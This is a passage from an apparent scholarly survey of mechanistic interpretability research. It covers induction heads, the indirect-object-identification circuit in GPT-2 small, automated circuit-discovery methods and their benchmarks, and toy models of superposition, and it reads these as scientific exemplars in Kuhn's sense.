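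Several groups then built artificial tasks on which the circuit forms quickly. Alberto Bietti and colleagues, in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), mixed word pairs that hold across all texts with pairs that hold only within one text, and described the weight matrices as memories that store associations. Gautam Reddy, in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-Context Classification Task* (2024), gave the model a list of labelled items and then one item to label. Ezra Edelman and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), trained on random sequences of a few symbols and kept redrawing the transition probabilities, so memorising them did not help. Aoyama and colleagues recount that the models first predicted every symbol equally, then predicted from how often each symbol had occurred in the context, and finally from which symbol had followed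 the current one. Aaditya Singh and colleagues, in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), held parts of the network fixed during training and identified three interacting subcircuits behind the sudden change.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem the most. They first trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer on the item-and-label task and found weights simple enough to read by eye. They then built a stripped-down version in which each layer's output is concatenated with its input instead of added to it. With vectors of length D, this model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. They proved that training moves those weights through only 19 dimensions, however large D is.

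The proof relies on symmetry, assuming that the data look the same after any rotation of the item, label or position vectors. Rotating everything then leaves the average gradient unchanged, and the only blocks of weights that every such rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of two fixed matrices (the identity, and the one that links an item's position to its label's). Weights that start at zero already have this form, so they keep it at every step. The proof requires the weights to start at exactly zero and each step to average over all possible data, but the weights from a run of ordinary training also had the predicted structure.

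Muşat and colleagues found that only three of the 19 numbers grew substantially. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label whose stored item matches, and one outputs that label. These are the steps of the induction circuit. When they allowed only those three numbers to change, the head formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner. They also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order and that the total time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

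Aoyama and colleagues worked with real text, and context length had the opposite effect on the number of training steps. They trained versions of GPT-2 with different batch sizes (B, the number of sequences per update) and context lengths (C), and fitted a formula for the number of updates U before induction heads appear:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62).

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about a third but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. Model size made no significant difference.

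The two results probably disagree because the tasks differ. Muşat and colleagues train the model only on its answer to the final item, so a longer context adds wrong candidates but no extra training signal. A model trained on ordinary text learns from its prediction at every position, and a longer passage contains more repetitions to learn from. If that is right, the quadratic law reflects the artificial task more than it reflects language models, and researchers should check that it holds for language models before applying it to them.

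The formula also has limits. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens before induction heads form, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Some of that agreement is automatic, because both numbers include the batch size multiplied by the context length, which varies enormously across the runs. The small models trained by Olsson and colleagues provide a rough outside check. They saw about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192, for which the formula predicts induction heads after roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but Aoyama and colleagues give the range for the Olsson paper as 1 to 3 billion. The Olsson team raised the learning rate slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could explain much of the delay. If it does, the formula needs a term for the learning rate.

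The experiments on data are more convincing. When Aoyama and colleagues changed how many passages contained repeated word pairs, while keeping batch size and context length fixed, induction heads began to form at about the same point in training but strengthened at different rates. With too few repetitions, they did not form at all. They also did not form on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, whereas contexts of only 4 tokens were enough on Lieberum's synthetic data. This difference supports his suggestion that what matters is how useful induction is on the dataset.

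*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, June 2026) offers a theory of the previous-token head, which is half of the induction circuit. It analyses a single attention layer that has to output the token before each position. The paper derives the probability of each attention pattern, given the training data and a random prior over the weights, and reduces the problem to a competition between attending equally to all tokens and attending only to the preceding one. With ordinary softmax attention, the best pattern jumps from one kind of solution to another at around 300 training sequences. With linear attention, a simplified variant that omits the softmax, the preceding-token pattern takes over gradually.

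Lavie and colleagues confirmed the jump with both standard training and their own sampling method. However, the jump occurs as the amount of data increases, while the change in the Olsson models occurred over the course of training. Their network also has one layer and receives the correct answer directly, so the theory helps explain the abrupt start of the first head but not the second head, which they leave for later work.

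These studies are all setting reuse, since each keeps the original circuit as the thing to explain. They also fit Kuhn's account of normal science well. Researchers accepted the two-head circuit, treated its sudden appearance as a puzzle, divided that puzzle into smaller ones and tightened the standards as they went. Muşat and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with the hypothesis that falling loss is linked to the formation of the head, test it on their own model, and add a stronger check by training only the three relevant numbers. Lavie and colleagues object that knowing how long a head takes to form cannot show whether the change is truly abrupt. They are demanding a stricter version of a claim in the 2022 paper, and under the second test such a demand is evidence for an exemplar.

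### New circuits in the form of the old one

The clearest case of template reuse is *Successor Heads* (2023), by Rhys Gould and colleagues. A successor head maps an item in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "three" to "four". Gould and colleagues studied it mainly through the OV circuit, as Elhage and colleagues had studied copying, but they had to change the test. Instead of checking whether a head raises the logit of the token it reads, they checked whether it raises the logit of that token's successor. They also had to include the first MLP layer in the path from token to output, which the 2021 framework had left out. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and traced part of the behaviour to features that represent a number's last digit. By the first test, this is adaptation, as Bernoulli's tank was.

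*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi and colleagues, ICML 2025) starts from the fact that a head that copies can supply the answer only if it is already in the context, whereas language models also infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. Minegishi and colleagues changed the copying task so that a small transformer had to do this. They found several sudden changes during training rather than one, each with its own circuit. The model first ignored the examples, then used part of the information in them, and finally used all of it. Although the circuits were new, the researchers kept the original form of explanation, in which a jump in ability during training corresponds to the formation of a specific arrangement of heads.

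*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses another case that the simple rule leaves open. Words such as "the", or "New" in "New York", have many different successors within one text, so finding an earlier copy does not settle which successor to predict. The paper proposes that an induction head handles this by adapting its attention to the context. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect, a control needed because zeroing many heads at once might damage any model. The experiment applies the ablation standard of the 2022 paper to models much larger than the ones the Anthropic team ablated. It shows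 that the heads are necessary for this task, but not that they account for most in-context learning.

These three cases show that template reuse happens, but not how common it is. Successor heads and the multi-phase circuits pass the first test clearly. The hierarchical case is closer to a refinement of the original head.

The evidence on the fifth test is moderately good. The studies by Muşat, Aoyama, Lavie and their colleagues appeared three or four years after the original work, came from universities and institutes in Zürich, Washington, Jerusalem and Germany, among others, and share none of the Olsson paper's 26 authors. The topic would probably have lasted even if it were only a fashion, because interest in in-context learning was strong throughout those years and a problem small enough for an exact proof attracts theorists anyway. Fashion is a weaker explanation for why these groups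 kept returning to the same two heads and explained them piece by piece.

### Papers that repeat the claim

Many citing papers adopt much less. Two surveys, *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) and *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), present induction heads as critical to in-context learning, though both hedge with "believed" or "assumed". Both also describe the circuit wrongly, saying that the first head finds the token to copy and the second copies it. In Elhage and colleagues' mechanism, the first head only records each token's predecessor, and the second finds the token and copies it. A reader who learned the circuit from either survey could use the term correctly but would have trouble building the smeared-key experiment, which depends on knowing what the first head contributes.

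Like some surveys, Muşat and colleagues misstate the larger claim in the introduction to their careful analysis of the circuit. They write that the 2022 paper "traces back the majority" of in-context learning to induction heads, omitting the word "might" and the distinction between small and large models. Aoyama and colleagues report the same claim as something the Olsson team "maintain", and add in a footnote that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) credit a different set of heads with learning from examples. The proofs and measurements in these papers build on the two-head circuit and do not depend on the claim about large models.

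## The indirect-object-identification circuit as template and test case

Induction heads also appear in the second of the three results, where they play a different role. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from the prompt to the predicted word. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Most earlier work had explained simple behaviours of small models, or had described larger models only in outline.

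### The task and how to score it

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates. They chose the task partly because a short algorithm solves it:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
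3. Output the name that is left.

They scored the model by its logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John). This averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, so GPT-2 small typically gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). It preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, but gave that name only 49% of the total probability on average. Because the logit difference compares only the two names, a circuit found with it explains how the model chooses between them, but not how the model determines that a name should come next.

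### Path patching

Overwriting one head's output changes what later heads receive, so ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters without showing where its effect goes. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to measure one head's effect on a chosen receiver, such as the query of a later head or the final residual stream. The method uses the original prompt and a second prompt of the same form with three unrelated names, none of which repeats, so the second prompt has no right answer.

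1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again. Overwrite the chosen head with its output from the second prompt, and freeze all the other heads at their original outputs. The MLP layers recompute as usual.
3. Record the value that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

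Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route through them, so any change in step 4 comes from the direct path.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the logit difference, and on average 59% of their attention went to the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, they passed names through each head's OV matrix (which determines what a head writes). The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. They then used path patching to find the earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries. These were the four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), which steer the name movers away from "John". Tracing the circuit back one more step, they found the heads that detect the repetition.

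Some of the heads in the circuit are induction heads. At the second "John", they attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. In its original role, an induction head would then raise the logit of that token. Here, the S-inhibition heads use its output to detect that "John" is repeated and to locate its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues confirmed that these were induction heads with the repeated-random-token test from the 2022 induction-heads paper. They omitted the 2021 paper's fuller check of the weights for lack of time.

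The pointer matters more than the name itself. By feeding the S-inhibition heads' outputs from specially altered prompts into the model, the researchers found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok,

where S_pos is 1 if the signal about the name's position is intact and −1 if they reversed it, and S_tok does the same for the signal about which name it was (with 0 for a random name). Reversing both should give −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

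The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are switched off |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
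| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at that token that "John" came before it |

The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads in seven classes, so the number of heads included in the circuit changed by two between versions.

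### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name prompts. They averaged within each template, which preserved information about grammar but removed information about the repeated name. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C work normally. For the whole model M, F(M) = 3.56.

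Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)|, the difference between the full model's score and the circuit's, to be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be badly incomplete. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with the first copy is perfectly faithful, but if a researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. Completeness rules this out by requiring

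|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every subset K of the circuit, where ∖K means "with K removed". The backup name movers show why this matters. Wang and colleagues discovered them when they switched off all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But a search that added components one at a time to maximize the difference reached 3.09, close to the original 3.56. Wang and colleagues therefore report that the circuit fails the strictest version of the test.

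Minimality requires every component v to matter in some situation, meaning that for some subset K,

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Every component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. That is a low bar, although it does exclude components that do nothing.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and the less clear-cut heads, differed from the model's score by only 0.1. It was more faithful than the full circuit but failed the easier completeness tests that the full circuit passed, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

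Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted "John had a good day", which used the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

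### New circuits on the IOI pattern

In *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (2023), Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 41. They reused the IOI paper's path patching, contrasting prompts and test of switching off everything outside the circuit. The IOI measure did not fit because many answers are right, so they replaced it with the total probability of the years above 41 minus that of the rest. Their contrasting prompts used a start year ending in 01, which does not rule out the lower numbers. They also had to include the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had left alone, because those layers turned out to do much of the comparing. The circuit recovered about 90% of the model's score.

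By the first test, this is a good case of an exemplar, because Hanna and colleagues had to find an equivalent of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" for a task with no single correct answer.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak stayed closer to the IOI analysis in *A Circuit for Python Docstrings in a 4-Layer Attention-Only Transformer* (2023). A docstring describes a function inside a program and often lists the function's arguments in order; the model has to predict the next argument name. Heimersheim and Janiak traced the behaviour backwards by patching, scored it by the logit of the right argument minus that of the strongest wrong one, and found "argument movers" that do what name movers do. They reused the form of the IOI explanation as well as its tools, but had to work out afresh how the model tracks its position in the list.

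In *How Does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), Jorge García-Carrasco, Alejandro Maté and Juan Trujillo found that GPT-2 completes "The Three Letter Acronym (TL" with "A" using a circuit of eight heads, including "letter movers". In *S³martCirc* (2026), Zheng, He and colleagues compare this circuit with the IOI circuit and point out that both contain previous-token heads and movers.

Wang and colleagues had found two heads in the IOI circuit that work against the right answer, but could only speculate that these heads help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall and colleagues, studied one of them on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers favour a second "love". By their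 measure, this account explains 76.9% of the head's effect. The paper answers a question left open by the IOI study more than it reuses the template, but under the fourth test that is also evidence for an exemplar.

The greater-than paper shares an author, Variengien, with the IOI paper, and the copy-suppression paper shares another, Arthur Conmy, so the four papers are not fully independent of the original. The docstring and acronym papers have no author in common with it. Kuhn would expect an exemplar to spread first through a small group of people who know one another's work, but a fashion that starts in one laboratory could look the same at this stage. The acronym paper is therefore the most useful of the four for the fifth test, even though it adapts the template less than the greater-than paper does.

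### From patching by hand to automatic search

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and four colleagues described the steps that earlier studies had in common: choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, then patching components to find the ones involved. They automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards through the model's edges, which are the routes from one component's output to another's input. It patches each edge in turn and deletes it if the output barely changes. The remaining edges form the circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand.

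ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it considers. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), avoids this by estimating all the effects at once. It treats the measure as if it changed in a straight line. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

s(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v,

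where x_u is u's output on the original prompt, x_u′ is its output on the contrasting prompt, and L is the measure, such as the logit difference. The last factor is the gradient, which gives the rate at which L changes with each number in v's input.

Suppose u outputs only two numbers, (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 2) on the contrasting one, and the gradient at v is (0.5, −0.25). The difference between the outputs is (2, −1), and the score is

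2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 1.25.

So EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.25, say from 3.56 to 2.31. We can score every edge this way by running the model on both prompts and computing gradients once, without patching any of them.

The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Suppose v's input is a single number, supplied entirely by u, that is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Suppose also that L rises one for one with this input until it levels off at 2.5. Patching the edge would lower L by 2.5, but EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the gradient at 4 is 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), by Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov, addresses this with EAP-IG, a variant that adds integrated gradients. This existing technique averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With four steps, at inputs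 of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With more steps, the score approaches 2.5.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that offers 13 search methods and lets users start one with a single command. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the library took 66 seconds to find and evaluate a circuit with EAP, 87 with EAP-IG and 3,322 with ACDC.

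This method reuse resembles Fujimura's package of standard techniques. A researcher can now produce a circuit for a new task without the judgment that the IOI study required at each step. The automatic methods return only a list of important components or edges, whereas Wang and colleagues also showed what the name movers copy and what signal the S-inhibition heads send.

### IOI as a benchmark

To test these methods, researchers needed a case with a known answer, and IOI was the best documented. Seth and colleagues call it "the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature".

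The most systematic comparison is in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". They chose two of its four tasks, IOI and arithmetic, because researchers had studied them extensively. They added two kinds of multiple-choice question because these had received less study. They warn that working repeatedly on the same tasks can produce methods that improve only on those tasks.

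Their results also suggest that IOI has lasted partly because researchers who want to keep working with GPT-2 small, a familiar model, have few tasks to choose from. The model completed 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but no more than 10% of the prompts for any of the other tasks.

The first track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It starts from a version of faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

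where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the model. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the components that help the model perform a task, while others wanted every component with an effect, including harmful ones like the negative name movers. So they replaced the single score with two. Both use circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and k is the proportion kept:

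CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

Suppose a method always leaves out the negative name movers and so gets f = 1.2 at every size. Its CPR of 1.2 looks excellent because higher is better, but its CMD is 0.2 and the ideal is 0, so the omission counts as an error. Mueller and colleagues are applying a stricter version of a standard from the IOI paper, which is evidence for an exemplar under the second test. Attribution methods such as EAP-IG did best on this track, along with methods that learn which components to keep through training.

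The second track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable inside an activation vector, such as which answer the model has selected. Each method splits the vector into parts, and the benchmark checks whether changing one part affects the model's behaviour as changing that variable should. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples of the desired behaviour. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the individual numbers in the vector, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons.

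Distributed alignment search is trained on the variable in question, so it is not surprising that it outperforms SAEs. The comparison with neurons counts more against SAEs, because neurons have no such advantage and need no extra training. But this comparison covers only one use of SAEs, finding a variable that the researcher has already specified.

Other groups then competed on the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved results on the first track by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects, and on the second by splitting the vector non-linearly. The second-track gains need some caution, since a sufficiently powerful non-linear method might compute the variable instead of finding it in the model.

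Three more recent tests of one method show how much the verdict on IOI depends on the way researchers set up the test. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, mix noise into every component's output h,

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ) × noise,

and train the weights λ so that the model's predictions stay the same while as much noise as possible gets in. Components that end up with λ near 1 form the circuit. The method needs no contrasting prompts. In their own tests on attention heads, it matched the published IOI circuit better than ACDC and two other methods did, although ACDC did better on greater-than. Seth and colleagues tested it on heads and whole MLP layers, and it came out in the middle of the six methods they compared. Zheng and colleagues tested it on heads and single MLP neurons in GPT-2, and the parts it selected did not even form a connected circuit. All three groups used IOI and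 the same family of models, but they gave the method different parts to choose from.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, S³martCirc, also tries to automate part of the interpretation. It estimates how important each component is and whether it transforms information or passes it on, using each estimate to inform the other. These two roles are much coarser than the original seven classes. They also fit the IOI circuit awkwardly, because Zheng and colleagues count name movers among the components that transform information, whereas Wang and colleagues identified them by how reliably they copy.

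To evaluate a circuit, Zheng and colleagues remove it from the model and measure how far accuracy falls. On IOI in GPT-2, removing the roughly 76 components that S³martCirc found cut accuracy by 96%, and removing a similar number at random had no effect. Removing the 38 components found by attribution patching with integrated gradients cut accuracy by only 0.2%, even though attribution methods were among the best in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues test whether the circuit is enough by itself, while Zheng and colleagues test whether the model can do the task without it. When a model has backup components, a circuit can pass the first test and fail the second. Zheng and colleagues' test is in effect one case of the completeness criterion, with K equal to the whole circuit. Completeness otherwise plays little part in these comparisons, although it exposed the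 original circuit's weaknesses.

Adhikari (2026) used IOI for a different purpose, to find the simplest mechanism that solves the task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reduced the sentences to symbols and trained tiny models on them from scratch. A single layer with two attention heads and no MLP achieved perfect accuracy. One head works additively and the other contrastively, and together they pick out the right name. The 2025 preprint adds that one head with the same number of parameters fails, and that it remains unknown how complex the sentences must become before two heads are no longer enough. This work reuses the setting, as theorists did with induction heads. It shows that the task alone does not require anything like 26 heads, so the size and redundancy of GPT-2's circuit must have another source, perhaps the other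 things the model has to do with the same heads.

### A hand-found circuit as the answer key

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC partly by how many components it correctly classified as inside or outside the published circuits. Bian and colleagues followed this approach, and Zheng and colleagues call the IOI circuit "ground-truth". The objection is that this treats one team's findings as the correct answer, so a new method loses points for departing from that team's choices even when it finds something the team missed.

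The IOI study gives this objection some force. Eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers that Wang and colleagues kept because their effects exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Not all later work uses the same list, since Seth and colleagues compare methods against a list of 15 heads. The treatment of MLP layers matters more. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, so their circuit lists no MLP layers, although they found that the model could not do the task when they switched off all the MLP layers after the first. A method that ranks an MLP layer highly therefore uses up a place that could have gone to a listed head.

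This happened in Seth and colleagues' comparison of six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that takes a different path between the two prompts. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model. The first score patches everything outside the circuit with values from the contrasting prompt, and the second sets it to zero. A value of 1 on either score means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour.

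| Method | Faithfulness (patching) | Faithfulness (zeroing) | Published heads in its top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

Of CD-T's top 15 components, 12 were MLP layers and none were published heads, yet its circuit was among the most faithful. EAP-GP found the most published heads, but its circuit did poorly when everything else was set to zero. ACDC's low scores are weak evidence about the method, because Seth and colleagues had to fit its list of edges into a fixed number of components.

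The CD-T result is less dramatic than it looks because the overlap count covers only the top 15 components. The circuit scored for faithfulness was at least three times as large and may well have included published heads ranked below the top 15. The table still shows that ranking the same methods by overlap and by faithfulness can produce very different orders.

Overlap scores also favour methods that resemble the one used to find the published circuit. When Zheng and colleagues measured how much of the IOI circuit each method recovered, only activation patching came close to S³martCirc. Patching may be more accurate, or it may score well because it repeats the procedure that produced the published circuit, and an overlap score cannot distinguish these explanations. Agreement from a method that works differently is more informative. IBCircuit uses noise and no contrasting prompts, so its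 success in Bian and colleagues' test gives the published heads some independent support. That support is weakened by Seth and colleagues' test, in which IBCircuit found five out of 15 heads.

One reply is to score methods by faithfulness instead of overlap with hand-found circuits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argued for this in 2024, after finding that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with hand-found ones, although the EAP circuits were less faithful. Mueller and colleagues' two faithfulness scores follow the same principle. Such scores don't require a hand-found circuit, but they still depend on what replaces the missing components, a problem that later re-tests examined directly. In the table above, EAP beats EAP-IG when the replacement is zero, the reverse of what Hanna and colleagues found. A faithful circuit also may not help with other work on the model. In one test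 by Seth and colleagues, on a different model and task, methods that found more faithful circuits tended to be worse guides to which parts of the model could safely be removed (a rank correlation of −0.78 across ten methods).

The other reply is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. *InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, is a collection of small transformers with planted circuits. During training, the researchers swap internal values between inputs and penalise the network unless its output changes as it would under their chosen algorithm. They also penalise the network if any component outside the planted circuit affects the output. Mueller and colleagues similarly trained a model with a known circuit for IOI. They score a circuit-finding method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside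 it.

Overlap is a fair measure when the circuit is planted, because the reference circuit is correct by construction. This is the best answer to the objection, but a planted circuit contains only what its designers thought to include. Wang and colleagues didn't expect backup name movers and found them only because the model kept working after they switched off the heads that seemed to matter most. Someone planting an IOI circuit before 2022 would have had no reason to include any, so a method could have scored perfectly on that model without being able to find them in GPT-2.

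## The toy model of superposition and studies in the same setting

Like a planted circuit, the toy model of superposition is useful because its designers know the right answer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built it in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. Earlier researchers had suspected this, but the team at Anthropic and Harvard knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a neural network.

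### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature xᵢ is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of n adjustable constants, the biases. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

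L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never helps the network, so it keeps only the m most important. With the ReLU, the result depends on how rarely the features are active. Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions. On dense data, the network kept two features at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

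### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why rarity matters. Let both features have importance 1, set the biases to zero, and let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. W is a pair of numbers.

One option is W = [1, 0], which keeps the first feature and drops the second. The loss is then x₂² whenever the second feature is active. Since an active x₂ is uniformly random between 0 and 1, x₂² averages 1/3, and the average loss is p/3.

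The other option is the antipodal pair W = [1, −1]. Now h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

- Suppose only the first feature is active, with x₁ = 0.8. Then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. The second output would have been −0.8, but the ReLU removes it. The loss is 0, and the same happens when only x₂ is active.
- Suppose both are active, with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5. Then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.5, so the loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. In general it is twice the square of the smaller value, which averages 1/3.

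Both features are active with probability p², so the average loss for the antipodal pair is p²/3. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the average loss is 0.0167 from dropping one feature and 0.0008 from sharing, which is twenty times less. Sharing adds loss only when both features are active at once, and as features get rarer, this overlap gets rarer much faster.

Importance matters too. If the second feature has importance I < 1, dropping it costs Ip/3 and sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6, so sharing is better when

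p < 2I/(1 + I).

For I = 0.1, that means p below about 0.18. The better solution switches from [1, 0] to [1, −1] where their losses cross, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They also trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and found regions with similarly sharp boundaries in which the network dropped the extra feature, had it share a dimension, or gave it its own.

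Elhage and colleagues published replications by several outside researchers with the paper. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, one of those researchers, solved the two-feature case exactly with the biases left out and found a solution the original team had missed. When both features are common and important, W is close to [0.71, 0.71], and the network outputs the average of the two features for each. For equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the antipodal pair's loss once p exceeds 4/7. McGrath also found that the best weights change smoothly across part of the diagram, so not every boundary in it is a true jump.

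### Geometry, and what it was supposed to show about real networks

Elhage and colleagues next trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions that match regular arrangements: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. During training, features jumped from one fraction to another, and the loss dropped suddenly as they did.

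Elhage and colleagues did not claim that most of this holds in real networks. They thought it "very unclear what to generalize" and suspected that the geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model. They did expect real networks to show superposition and a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons. Their main evidence was agreement with earlier observations, which is a fairly weak test because those facts were already known. For example, the vision network InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer.

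### Changing one thing at a time

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy model on a fixed dataset instead of an unlimited supply of fresh data. The network stored individual training examples in superposition when the dataset was small, and features when it was large. Double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, occurred between the two. According to the abstract, superposition is expected in memorisation because a network that memorises texts never has to recall two at once, so they can't interfere. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Adam Jermyn and two colleagues returned to an intermediate regime.

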